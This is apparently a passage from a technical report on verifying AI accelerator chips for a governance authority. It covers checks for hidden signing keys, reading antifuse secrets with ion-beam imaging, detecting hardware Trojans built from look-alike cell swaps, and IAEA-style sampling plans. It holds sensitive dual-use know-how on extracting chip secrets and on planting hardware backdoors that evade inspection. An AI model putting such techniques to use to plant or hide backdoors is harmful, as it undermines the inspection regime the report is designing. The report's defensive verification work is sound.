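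A subtler trial can show whether the chip compares all 384 bits of the key hash, which form twelve blocks of 32. The tester can generate lists of keys until the hash of one matches the approved hash in the first block, which takes about four billion attempts, or minutes of computing. The tester then does the same for each of the other eleven blocks. A chip that compared only one block would accept one of the twelve lists.

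The authority has to be careful with its own test files, since any chip with its key would run them. The test files should do nothing except show that they have started.

### Why refusals can't rule out an unknown key

A tester is even less likely to find a hidden key by trial than to guess a secret unlock number. The tester would have to sign a file with the matching private key, and the type of elliptic-curve cryptography that Caliptra uses has about 2³⁸⁴, or 4 × 10¹¹⁵, possible private keys. If the chip stores a 384-bit hash instead of the key, the chance of a match is just as small.

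A laboratory that runs 1,000 chips for a year, with each chip making five attempts a second, makes 1.6 × 10¹¹ attempts. The chance that any of them uses the hidden key is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵.

Bayes' rule shows how little such a year of refusals should change anyone's mind. Let p be the inspector's initial estimate of the probability that the chip has a hidden key, q the chance that one attempt finds it, and n the number of refusals. The estimate after the tests is:

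p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p]

If q is 2⁻³⁸⁴, (1 − q)ⁿ is almost exactly 1, so the result is almost exactly p. If an inspector put the chance of a hidden key at 10 per cent beforehand, the estimate afterwards would be the same to more than 100 decimal places.

If a chip refuses code signed with a key that the tester has, that is evidence that the chip doesn't accept that key. The authority should collect leaked keys, the sample keys that come with development kits and the chipmaker's own test keys, and try each of them on the chip. The test keys in the PKfail case would have been on this list once they had leaked. These tests would not catch a chipmaker that generated a new key and kept it secret.

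### What a first-start check can find

For a chip that works like Caliptra, with the authority's countersignature on its certificate, the checks would catch the following faults on any chip that the authority tested:

| Fault | How it would show up |
|---|---|
| Wrong root key in the fuses | The signed settings don't match, and the chip refuses the authority's firmware |
| Known test key still accepted | The chip runs a file signed with that key |
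| Debug access left open | The certificate has the debug flag, or the chip can't use its factory identity because Caliptra erases or replaces its secrets in that state |
| Chip sold in a factory state | The certificate has the flag for an unprovisioned or manufacturing state |
| Swapped or uninspected part | The chip has no certificate from the authority, or its identifier isn't in the authority's records |

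These are mostly errors or frauds in provisioning and distribution, which can affect a single chip in a batch. An inspector who opened a few chips could easily miss them, so every chip is worth testing.

The checks would miss a built-in key or unlocking circuit that the designer left out of the measurements. They would also miss a second processor that loads its own firmware without reporting it, and a chip that behaves correctly until it receives a secret signal. If the chipmaker had designed the circuits to report a false key hash, the inspector would have to open the chip to find out.

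If any key-related fuse were still writable after the chip was sold, the authority would have to keep repeating the attestation for as long as that fuse remained writable.

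## Opening a chip to read its key and compare its circuits with the design

The electrical checks described so far all depend on circuits that the chipmaker designed. A laboratory that opens the chip can read the stored bits under a microscope without using those circuits, and can photograph the chip's circuits to compare them with the approved layout. Both procedures normally destroy the chip, so the results apply directly only to the samples opened.

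### Getting down to the circuits

A chip's transistors lie on one face of a thin piece of silicon. In an advanced chip, more than a dozen layers of metal wiring sit on top of them, separated by insulating oxide. Short vertical plugs called vias connect each layer to the next. The finest wires are next to the transistors, and the coarsest are at the top.

The laboratory first removes the package. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues dissolved it with fuming nitric acid, cleaned the chip with acetone and glued it to a carrier so that they could polish it evenly (*Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, 2025).

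To photograph the wiring, technicians remove the chip's layers one at a time from the top. The University of Florida's *Lecture 10 IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) gives the steps for chips with aluminium wires. Technicians polish the surface flat, etch away oxide to expose the metal, and photograph it. They then remove the aluminium and the titanium around it with wet chemicals, and polish the oxide flat for the next layer. A final wet etch shows the regions of the silicon that form the transistors. Advanced chips have copper wires, which need different chemistry.

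If the laboratory only needs to see the transistors, it can remove the bare silicon from the back of the chip and leave the wiring in place. This is much quicker, but the photographs don't show how the wires connect the transistors.

### Reading ROM and fuses

Zonenberg and colleagues, who work at the security company IOActive, describe how each common type of permanent memory gives up its contents:

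| Memory | How it stores a bit | How to see the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | A printed feature in a metal or via layer | Delayer to that layer and photograph it, then have software convert the pictures to data |
| Laser fuse | A strip of the top metal layer, cut or uncut | Use an ordinary optical microscope, with no delayering |
| Metal fuse | A thin wire, melted or intact | Remove any layers above it and use an electron microscope |
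| Silicide fuse | A metal-rich film at transistor level, which a strong current has or hasn't pushed aside | Remove the wiring and use an electron microscope |
| Modern antifuse | An insulating film about a nanometre thick, punctured or intact | The puncture is too small for a scanning electron microscope |

Reading mask ROM is so well established that enthusiasts do it with open-source software to preserve old video games. But an inspector has to photograph the right layer. When Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, revised its RP2350 processor, it replaced the boot ROM by changing only the wiring layers, according to *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. Photographs of the transistors alone would look the same for both versions, although they start up with different code.

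Antifuses are harder to read than fuses. An antifuse starts to conduct when a high voltage punctures its insulating film, whereas a fuse stops conducting when it is blown. A transmission electron microscope can show the puncture, but only after a technician cuts out a thin slice containing the bit or a few neighbouring ones. Each slice takes roughly a day, and one laboratory quoted Zonenberg and colleagues about $3,000 per slice. At that rate, a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars to read. Suppliers therefore advertised antifuses as almost impossible to read.

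### The RP2350 experiment

Zonenberg and colleagues found a much cheaper way to read antifuses while competing in Raspberry Pi's RP2350 hacking challenge. The RP2350 is a processor made on a 40-nanometre process, and it stores the hash of its secure-boot key in antifuses.

Researchers ground the chip down to the lowest metal layer with diamond abrasive film. They then used a focused ion beam, a fine beam of charged gallium atoms, to mill away the remaining metal over one section of the memory at a time, exposing the metal contacts to the memory cells. Scanning the contacts with the same beam at low power left positive charge on them. If a cell held a 1, its insulating film was punctured, so the charge drained away and the contact looked bright. If the film was intact, the charge stayed and the contact looked dark. An electron beam showed no difference because its negative charge switched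 the cells' transistors off.

The difference was more than 100 shades of grey, enough for software to read the bits reliably. After about a day of preparation, the team scanned a 4,096-bit section in roughly an hour. Matching the contacts to their addresses took two more chips and three days, but a laboratory has to do that only once for each chip model. An ion-beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university laboratory rents one out for about $200 an hour, or about $400 with an operator.

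The method has one important limitation. Cells in this memory share contacts in pairs, so a bright contact means that at least one cell of the pair holds a 1. If X is the row that should contain the authority's hash and Y is the neighbouring row, the picture shows

Z = X OR Y

If the approved design leaves Y blank, Z should equal the expected hash. A second hash hidden in Y would go unnoticed only if every 1 in it were opposite a 1 in X. Each pair of bits has a three in four chance of meeting this condition, so the chance that an unrelated 384-bit hash would go unnoticed is (3/4)³⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁸. A dishonest factory could not search through enough keys to find one whose hash would go unnoticed. It could hide a single-bit setting opposite a 1, though, so the authority should require a declared 0 opposite every setting that affects security.

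Zonenberg (2025), in *Extracting Antifuse Secrets from the DEF CON 32 badge (RP2350)*, expects that further work could separate the paired bits, and thinks other 40-nanometre products with the same family of memory are highly likely to be readable. The physics should apply to many other antifuse memories, but nobody knows yet which ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that laboratories can read stored bits, but weaker evidence that they could read the fuses in a 3-nanometre accelerator.

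Preparing a chip for reading can also change the data stored in it. When the team tried thinning a chip with a beam of argon ions, every antifuse in the array changed to 1. A chipmaker accused of writing the wrong hash could claim that the laboratory had changed it, so both sides should agree on a method beforehand and test it on chips with known contents.

Chipmakers have reason to make this kind of reading harder, because the same memories hold secrets. Zonenberg and colleagues suggest writing the opposite value into the neighbouring cell, so that every contact looks bright. Raspberry Pi has not changed the memory but has promised guidance on storing secrets in it safely. If a chipmaker protected all its fuses this way, inspectors could not read the root key either. The designer should put the key hash, which isn't secret, in a separate, unprotected array.

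### What a matching hash shows

Finding the expected hash this way proves that the authority's hash is in that chip, even if the chip's own circuits would have misreported it. But the boot process might never use the fuses that hold the hash, the chip might hold a second hash elsewhere, or the circuit that compares keys might be flawed, as AMD's was.

The laboratory can also read the rest of the opened chip's fuses, compare every bit with the approved fuse map, and look for memories that the chipmaker has not declared. Zonenberg and colleagues note that memories are easy to recognise because they are regular, while logic generated by layout software consists of millions of gates with no obvious landmarks. They mention this as a way to protect a decryption circuit from attackers, but a dishonest chipmaker or foundry could also use it to hide a shadow key by building the key out of ordinary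 logic gates. To find such a key, the inspector has to compare the logic with the layout, gate by gate.

### Searching four real chips for planted changes

The best public test of this comparison comes from Bochum, Germany. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues examined four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, where smaller numbers mean newer processes with smaller features. Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and their layouts.

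The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos secretly edited the layouts to make the genuine chips appear to contain changes (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, 2023). The rest of the team had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

Layout software builds logic from standard cells, ready-made groups of transistors that each perform one small function. It puts filler cells, which do nothing, in any leftover space. Moos made ten changes to each chip's layout. Four simulated a foundry putting a working cell where the design had filler, and six simulated a foundry replacing one working cell with another. In all, 40 of about 3.4 million cells differed, or roughly one in 85,000.

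The searchers milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide. They took several thousand pictures of the cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the pictures, corrected the distortion this caused, and lined them up with the layout.

The software then cut out a picture of each cell. Where the layout had filler, it looked for vias, which show up as bright dots and shouldn't appear in filler. It compared every other cell with a reference picture of the same cell type.

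| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

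The team found 37 of the 40 changes and had 517 false alarms, few enough for one person to check by eye. Debris and dust caused some of the false alarms, because a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on a 28-nanometre chip. They thought a clean room and an electron microscope built for chip imaging would help.

Finding every added cell is encouraging because a foundry that wanted a second key would need a circuit to compare incoming keys with it, which would probably take several hundred extra cells for a 384-bit hash. Searchers might miss a few of those cells, but they would be very unlikely to miss them all.

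The experiment did not test everything an authority needs to check. Puschner and colleagues assumed they could trust the original layout, but an authority can't assume that. They also photographed only the cells, so they could have missed a foundry's changes to the wiring between genuine cells.

### Different cells that look the same

The three misses, all at 28 nanometres, could have been due to poor pictures or to cells that really do look alike. The team published its pictures, and Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used them to find out which. They lined up 50 pictures of each cell type and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every two types that had the same width but different functions:

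similarity = matching vias ÷ all vias in the two cells

If 12 of 16 vias match, for example, the similarity is 0.75. The average similarity was 0.35 to 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres, so better pictures would not solve the whole problem.

Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner's team had missed, and cut false alarms among replaced cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres, however, it raised more than 5,000 false alarms because it misclassified bright spots in the images as vias.

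Moos chose his changes at random, but a real attacker would choose replacements that look like the original. At 28 nanometres, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. Four paired an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The fifth paired an XOR cell, which outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ, with an XNOR cell, which outputs a 1 when they are the same. At 90 nanometres, one XOR and XNOR pair had identical vias, and at 65 there were none. Swapping the cells in any of these pairs inverts a signal without moving a wire.

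If an inspector misses each swapped cell with probability m, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all n swaps in a Trojan is about mⁿ. Puschner's team missed half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres. At that rate, three random swaps would all escape detection one time in eight, and twenty would escape about one time in a million. For perfect look-alikes, m is close to 1, so an attacker can make many swaps with little added risk of being caught.

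Dorschel and colleagues laid out 65-nanometre and 28-nanometre versions of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan. Ibex checks whether a program has enough privilege to use protected memory and settings. Three cell swaps in the 65-nanometre version, or two in the 28-nanometre version, made this check always pass. Any program could then read the secrets in protected memory or interfere with secure boot. The swaps needed no new wiring. Dorschel and colleagues did not manufacture the chips, but they could tell how the swapped cells would look by using Puschner's pictures of the same cell libraries.

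Ordinary testing would catch this backdoor, because the processor allows every forbidden request. It would also catch a swap that made a chip accept any firmware. A hidden route that opened only on a secret signal could escape such tests, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to need many more swaps and more skill. OpenTitan's codes for "true" and "false" differ in eight bits, which should also force an attacker to change more cells.

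### A key built from ordinary gates

At 40 nanometres, the most similar pair was a tie-high cell, which supplies a constant 1, and a tie-low cell, which supplies a constant 0. Dorschel and colleagues could not tell them apart with any method they tried. They did not discuss keys, but the finding suggests a serious problem for a root key that the designer wires into the logic.

A designer could wire in a 384-bit hash of the root key with 384 tie cells, one for each bit, connected to the circuit that makes the comparison. From the back, the cells would look the same whatever the hash was, so the laboratory couldn't read it. A foundry could also substitute the hash of a different key by swapping about 192 of the cells, and the image wouldn't change.

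A foundry that replaced the authority's only key would be caught when the chip refused the authority's firmware. Reserve keys, which the authority might not use for years, would be better targets. If each had its own set of tie cells, the foundry could replace one and the chip would still behave normally. To rule this out, the authority would have to sign a test file with each reserve key and check that the chip accepts each one. A single Caliptra-style hash of the full key list would avoid the problem, because any change to it would also disable the key in use.

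Layout software often removes tie cells to save space. Checking that an input equals 1 requires only the input itself, while checking that it equals 0 requires an inverter. The hash is then encoded in which inputs have inverters, and at 28 nanometres some of those inverters might look like buffers.

Photographing the lowest wiring layer from the front might show which constant a tie cell supplies, since Dorschel and colleagues expect this method to distinguish some other pairs of cells. It would probably not distinguish XOR cells from XNOR cells, because their contacts are in the same places. A mask ROM is a safer place for the authority's key than scattered gates, because laboratories already know how to read one.

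### Barring the look-alikes

Dorschel and colleagues kept easily confused cells out of the design by telling the layout software not to use any cell from the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres. This barred nine cell types, each in eight variants. The Ibex design grew by 0.013 per cent, its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent and its power consumption rose by 0.022 per cent.

A foundry could still insert a barred cell, but it would no longer look like any cell in the approved layout. The chipmaker has to apply the rule before layout, so the authority would need to include it in the design requirements. Somebody also has to examine each cell library once, using the foundry's drawings or photographs of a sample chip. Dorschel and colleagues also want foundries to design libraries in which no two cells share a via pattern.

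They predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart on newer processes. If so, an authority might have to bar many more cell types at 3 nanometres than at 28, and nobody has measured the drawbacks of doing so.

### Changes that leave every shape alone

A foundry can also alter a transistor by changing its doping, which leaves the shapes in the metal and silicon as the designer drew them. Doping means adding small amounts of other elements to silicon to control which kind of charge carries the current. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described how changing the doping of a few transistors could fix a gate's output at a constant value. One of their examples was a circuit modelled on Intel's random number generator, altered so that an attacker could predict its output.

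Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues replied in 2014 that a laboratory can see such changes. They stripped a chip down to its contacts and scanned it with electron and ion beams. Differently doped regions looked brighter or darker because they held charge differently, an effect IOActive later used on antifuses.

Dorschel and colleagues agree that images sensitive to doping could distinguish some look-alike cells, but expect taking them evenly across a whole chip to be expensive and difficult. A laboratory could more realistically image a small area this way, such as the gates that decide whether a signature is valid. Dorschel and colleagues limited their study to cell swaps because they consider practical defences impossible against a foundry that can change anything. An authority that suspects a whole foundry, rather than one employee, would also need to monitor production.

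### X-rays

X-rays could let inspectors check the wiring without removing it. Levi and Aeppli (2022) say in *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* that they began working on this because grinding chips away layer by layer was slow and destructive.

Lenses cannot focus X-rays finely enough to show a chip's smallest wires, so a method called ptychography forms the image without them. A beam hits the chip at many overlapping spots, a detector records how the chip scatters the X-rays at each one, and a computer reconstructs the image. Turning the chip to different angles lets the computer build a three-dimensional picture. *New X-ray world record*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, describes how the institute and its partners imaged part of a modern chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. Their previous record, from 2017, was 15 nanometres.

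Setting the new record required cutting out a piece less than 5 micrometres wide with an ion beam, which destroyed the chip. Covering a root of trust the size of Caliptra (a quarter of a square millimetre) would take more than 12,000 such pieces, and the cuts between them would destroy circuits.

The institute scans flat, uncut samples with a variant called laminography, which tilts the chip in the beam. The researchers used it to image a chip made on a 16-nanometre process at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. A coarse scan took 30 hours and a closer scan of selected areas took another 60, according to the technology site HEXUS. The researchers predicted that scans would become 1,000 to 10,000 times faster within five or six years.

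X-ray ptychography is still too slow for large-scale chip inspection, according to *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). The team is working on faster scans that use the regular layers of a chip and also reduce radiation damage. Because of this damage, an inspector should not assume that a chip still works properly after a detailed scan.

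The institute has since upgraded its synchrotron, the particle accelerator that produces the X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* says the upgrade could let researchers image brain tissue up to 100 times faster. It might also speed up chip imaging, since copper wires show up more clearly than tissue does.

Smaller X-ray machines would spare inspectors a trip to a synchrotron, but their images are coarser. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that, with its earlier detector, needed about 240 hours to scan one region of a chip. Other laboratory systems reach resolutions of 100 to 150 nanometres on chips, but require more destructive preparation. According to the same paper, synchrotrons are expected to always have better resolution and speed.

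The wires in the lowest layers of a 3- to 5-nanometre chip are roughly 10 to 15 nanometres wide. X-ray imaging of an uncut chip at 18.9-nanometre resolution would blur them together but would show the coarser wires above. Inspectors could already use X-rays to check the upper wiring around a root of trust. They would still need electron microscopes for the cells, and voltage contrast or something like it for antifuses.

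### From test chips to an accelerator

The largest chip area in the Bochum experiment was about 2 square millimetres. An H100's main chip covers about 800. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to photograph it. Newer processes also need sharper pictures. Halving the distance between pixels in both directions would quadruple the number of pixels and raise the time to about 14 years, or a little over a month with 120 microscopes.

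False alarms would also increase with the number of cells. Puschner's team had 360 among 1.47 million cells at 28 nanometres, so the same rate would produce about 245,000 on a chip with a billion cells. Dorschel's method would produce about 60,000 for replaced cells, if newer cells were no harder to tell apart. Specialised microscopes and better software should reduce both the time and the errors, but nobody seems to have published a comparable search of a 3- to 5-nanometre chip.

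An inspector also has to check the wiring, which neither team did. Baker and colleagues say that determining whether a scanned layout matches the design's source code is an unsolved research problem. The check is easier if the authority already has a layout that reviewers have traced back to the source code, because a laboratory can then compare the pictures with that layout.

An accelerator's package usually holds several stacks of memory chips beside the main chip, and each stack rests on a base chip with its own logic. If the accelerator's control processors run code from this memory, a maliciously designed base chip could replace approved code after the signature check. Inspectors would then have to open the memory stacks too, unless the main chip kept its security code in its own memory or rechecked that code at every read.

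X-rays can already be used to inspect a chip's package before anyone opens it. *Advancing Semiconductor Packaging with Micro- and Nano-Scale 3D X-Ray* (Gelb, Gul and colleagues, 2026), from the equipment maker Applied Materials, describes microscopes that automatically find misaligned connections and tiny gaps between stacked chips. These microscopes should also be able to show an extra chip or an unexpected connection, though they would not show what the circuits do.

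### Photographing only the root of trust

The work becomes manageable if the laboratory limits the detailed search to the root of trust. At the speed of the 28-nanometre scan, scanning a quarter of a square millimetre takes about nine hours, or about 37 hours with four times as many pixels. For such a small area, the laboratory could also justify taking doping-sensitive images, imaging every wiring layer and having a person check every doubtful cell.

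The inspected area would have to include the boot ROM, the key fuses and the circuits that carry the fuse values to the signature check. To rule out a decoy, inspectors would also have to follow the reset and power lines from there to the computing units. These lines may cross much of the chip, but inspectors could trace them without photographing every cell along the way. They could use X-rays for the parts in the upper layers. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes scanning a chosen region of a circuit 2 millimetres square without cutting the region out.

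A second processor that starts on its own, or a hidden way to load code, could still be anywhere in the other 799 square millimetres. A quick, coarse scan of the whole chip might reveal an undeclared memory or a large block that isn't in the layout, but it would probably miss a few swapped cells.

The designer can make the inspection easier by keeping the root of trust in one compact block, with its key in mask ROM and no look-alike cells. A separate guarantee processor like the one in flexHEG would help more. It doesn't have to do heavy arithmetic, so a foundry could make it on an older process, where laboratories have shown they can find small changes. Of the four cell libraries that Dorschel and colleagues studied, the 65-nanometre one had no identical pairs, although images of it produced the most false alarms. Inspectors could then examine every cell and wire in the processor that checks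 the authority's signature, though they would still have to rule out other data paths on the accelerator.

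## How many chips to open and how to choose them

How much a laboratory can infer about a production run from the chips it opens depends on how a cheat would have distributed the hidden second key among the run's chips.

### Printed keys and written keys

A few samples from each mask set are enough to catch a hidden second key in the masks, if the laboratory can recognise it. The total depends on the number of mask sets, not the number of chips sold. For example, three chips from each of five sets would make 15.

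Baker and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could work faster by grinding each of many copies of a chip down to a different layer and scanning them all at once, but this destroys more chips.

The number of chips opened matters much more when a key is in the fuses of only selected chips than when it is in every chip. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on hardware Trojans, makes this point about any change made to only part of a batch.

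Even then, large samples are not always necessary. If the circuit that reads the fuses reports them accurately, an electrical reading of every chip's fuses would expose an extra hash. If the circuit misreports them, its design is in the masks, so opening a few chips could reveal it. Large samples protect against tampering that both checks could miss, such as a misreporting circuit built from look-alike cells, or a foundry swapping a mask for a few wafers. At 60 chips per wafer, 17 wafers would supply about 1,000 altered accelerators.

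### The chance of drawing a bad chip

Suppose a production run has N chips, d of them bad, and the laboratory opens n chips chosen at random. The chance that at least one of these is bad is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good chips. A simpler formula is nearly as accurate when the laboratory opens a small share of the run:

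P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ

This approximation assumes that each bad chip independently has an n/N chance of being in the sample. It is conservative, because the true chance of catching at least one bad chip is never lower than the estimate (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019, *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*).

The table applies the formula to a run of 4 million accelerators, assuming that each costs $30,000.

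| | 300 opened | 4,000 opened | 12,000 opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the opened chips | $9 million | $120 million | $360 million |
| 40,000 bad (1 per cent) | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 bad | 7% | 63% | 95% |
| 100 bad | 0.7% | 10% | 26% |
| 1 bad | 0.0075% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

If a fixed percentage of the chips is bad, 300 samples work about as well for a production run of 40 million as for one of 4 million. If the cheat needs only a fixed number of bad chips, the sample has to grow with the run. With 1,000 bad chips among 40 million, it would take about 120,000 samples to have the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

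Small runs are no easier when the cheat needs only a few chips. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding one of 50 bad chips among 100,000, a laboratory would have to destroy about 9 per cent of them. With 5 bad chips among 10,000, it would have to destroy about 60 per cent. (*TPAD*, which uses the same two examples, gives 8 and 58 per cent.)

A run with 1,000 bad chips would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing 12,000 clean samples. That doesn't mean a run that produces them is 95 per cent likely to be entirely clean.

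### When the laboratory can miss a bad chip

These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every bad chip it opens. If it recognises one with probability q, the formula becomes:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qn/N)ᵈ

With q = 0.5, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad chips with 12,000 samples falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Getting back to 95 per cent would take about 24,000 samples, costing $720 million.

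A change in the masks appears in every chip made from them. If inspecting one chip finds the change with probability q, and misses are independent, the chance of finding it in at least one of n chips is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.5, five chips would give a 97 per cent chance. Opening more chips helps when a speck of dust hides the change, because the dust won't be in the same place on the next chip. It doesn't help when the change is missed because two cells look identical, since they will look identical in every chip.

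The authority therefore needs to measure q, the probability that the laboratory detects a changed chip when it examines one. It could mix prepared chips into the samples without telling the laboratory which they are. Preparing a chip with the wrong key in its fuses would be easy. To imitate a changed circuit, the authority could edit the layout that the laboratory compares with its pictures, as the Bochum researchers did. If the laboratory found all of 30 planted changes of one kind, the authority could be 95 per cent confident that q was at least 0.9 for that kind.

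### The proposal to test one in a thousand

Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one in 1,000 finished flexHEG devices, or 4,000 from a run of 4 million. The laboratory would first test how the devices behave, partly by feeding them many unexpected inputs, then check that they disable themselves when someone tampers with them, and finally photograph the chips in detail.

For a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, they calculate a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. This is correct (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632), but they mislabel the formula in a footnote as the probability that the sample contains none of the bad devices, which is 37 per cent.

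They also suggest that the laboratory could save money by photographing only some of the sampled devices. That would make a shadow key much harder to find, because behavioural tests would almost certainly miss it. If the laboratory photographed one in ten of its samples, it would photograph only one device in 10,000 overall. If 1,000 devices contained the hidden circuit, the chance of catching at least one would be about 10 per cent.

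Whether 1,000 is the right number to plan for depends on the cheater's goal. Aarne and Petrie think that evading limits on AI development would take many compromised chips. A few would be enough to fine-tune a model against the rules, and one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Sampling can deter someone from building a secret cluster, but it gives almost no protection against a single compromised chip.

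### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons, has a standard answer to the question of how many bad items to plan for. It starts from the amount of material needed for a bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium, and works out the smallest number of containers that a cheat would have to falsify to get it. Its glossary, IAEA (2022), then gives the sample size as:

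n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

D is that smallest number of containers, and β is the largest chance of missing all of them that the agency will accept. This is the approximate formula from above, rearranged. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that it gives a sample size at most three larger than the exact formula does in every case that matters to the agency. For accelerators, three extra samples would cost $90,000.

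The agency commonly uses three levels of assurance. For 4 million accelerators and D = 1,000, they would require:

| Level | Chance of detection | Chips to open | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 893 | $27 million |
| Medium | 50% | 2,772 | $83 million |
| High | 90% | 9,200 | $276 million |

An authority for AI chips would need its own equivalent of the 8 kilograms, expressed as the number of unlocked accelerators it considers dangerous. It would have to lower that number as chips became more powerful.

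The agency also varies how closely it examines each item. Krieger and colleagues give the example of a pond holding 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each with 96 rods and 2 kilograms of plutonium. A cheat could take all the rods from four assemblies or one rod from each of 384. The quickest instrument takes a few seconds per assembly but detects a theft only if every rod is gone. The slowest takes seven minutes but can detect a single missing rod. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft, whichever way the cheat chose, inspectors would need 379 measurements with the slowest instrument, 543 with an intermediate one and 172 with the quickest.

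The same approach would suit chips. The authority could read every chip electrically, read the fuses of several thousand under an ion beam, and examine the circuits cell by cell in a few from each mask set. Scanning the root of trust in 12,000 chips could take one microscope about 50 years, at the 37 hours per chip estimated earlier for sharper pictures. If IOActive's method works on newer chips, ion-beam scans of the fuses would take about 12,000 hours of machine time at its speed, costing less than $5 million at commercial rates, plus about a day of preparation per chip.

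### Paying for the destroyed chips

Most of the cost is the chips themselves. The $360 million for 12,000 accelerators is a large sum for an inspectorate but only 0.3 per cent of the $120 billion that the whole run would cost, so a levy on each sale could cover it.

If a separate guarantee processor checks the authority's signature, the laboratory could open that instead and destroy fewer new accelerators. Aarne and Petrie roughly estimate that all the security measures would cost 5 per cent as much as the accelerator, or $1,500 here, so 12,000 sample processors would cost at most $18 million. The authority would have to take the samples before assembly, or find a way to remove the processors from their tamper-proof enclosures without ruining the accelerators.

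Broken chips could help too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre. The centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. At that rate, owners of 4 million chips would discard 18,000 a year. A chip with faulty memory still has its root of trust, so it could be used to check the masks. Broken chips couldn't replace the random sample, because an owner who knew which chips had a second key would never hand those over.

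The authority could also spread the sampling over several years. Opening 2,400 randomly chosen chips a year for five years gives the same 95 per cent chance as opening 12,000 at once, provided the bad chips stay in use and on the list. But the cheat could use the bad chips in the meantime.

If the laboratory finds a bad chip, the authority should stop accepting chips from the same source and draw a further sample to find out how far the problem extends. The IAEA has a separate type of sampling plan for this purpose.

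### Drawing at random when neither side trusts the other

If the chipmaker chose the samples, it could pick only chips without a second key. If the authority chose them in private, the chipmaker could accuse it of singling out one company's products, or a bribed official could reveal the selection in advance. Choosing them with a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule, avoids these problems. *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, from the American standards agency NIST, recommends beacons for choosing what to audit, and NIST also lists selecting random lots for quality checks as a use. China might not trust a beacon run by the American government, so a network with operators in many countries would be better.

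Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a suitable procedure called NoCherry. They designed it for auditing secret collections of test questions for AI models, but it could work for chips as follows:

1. The chipmaker lists every chip with its mask set, lot and test site. It combines each entry with a secret random number and hashes the result, so that the hashes don't reveal its customers or sales.
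2. It signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers.
3. Seconds later, the beacon issues a number that nobody could have predicted. NoCherry uses a network that issues one every three seconds.
4. A published formula turns that number and the list into a selection, which anyone can recompute.
5. The chipmaker reveals the selected entries, and the authority collects those chips. A missing chip counts as a failure.

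A chipmaker could still try to cheat by registering five versions of the list in different orders and showing the authority only the one whose draw missed the bad chips. If each draw had a 5 per cent chance of missing them, there would be a 23 per cent chance that at least one of the five did. To prevent this, the authority and the chipmaker agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the authority checks which list each server holds. As long as at least one of the servers it requires is honest, the chipmaker can't abandon an unlucky draw and start again.

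Karamuk and colleagues warn that their procedure can't show that the list is complete. A chip the maker left off will never come up in a draw. The authority would have to compare the list with the number of dies printed, and treat any unlisted chip found in a data centre as a violation.

### Covering every lot and test site

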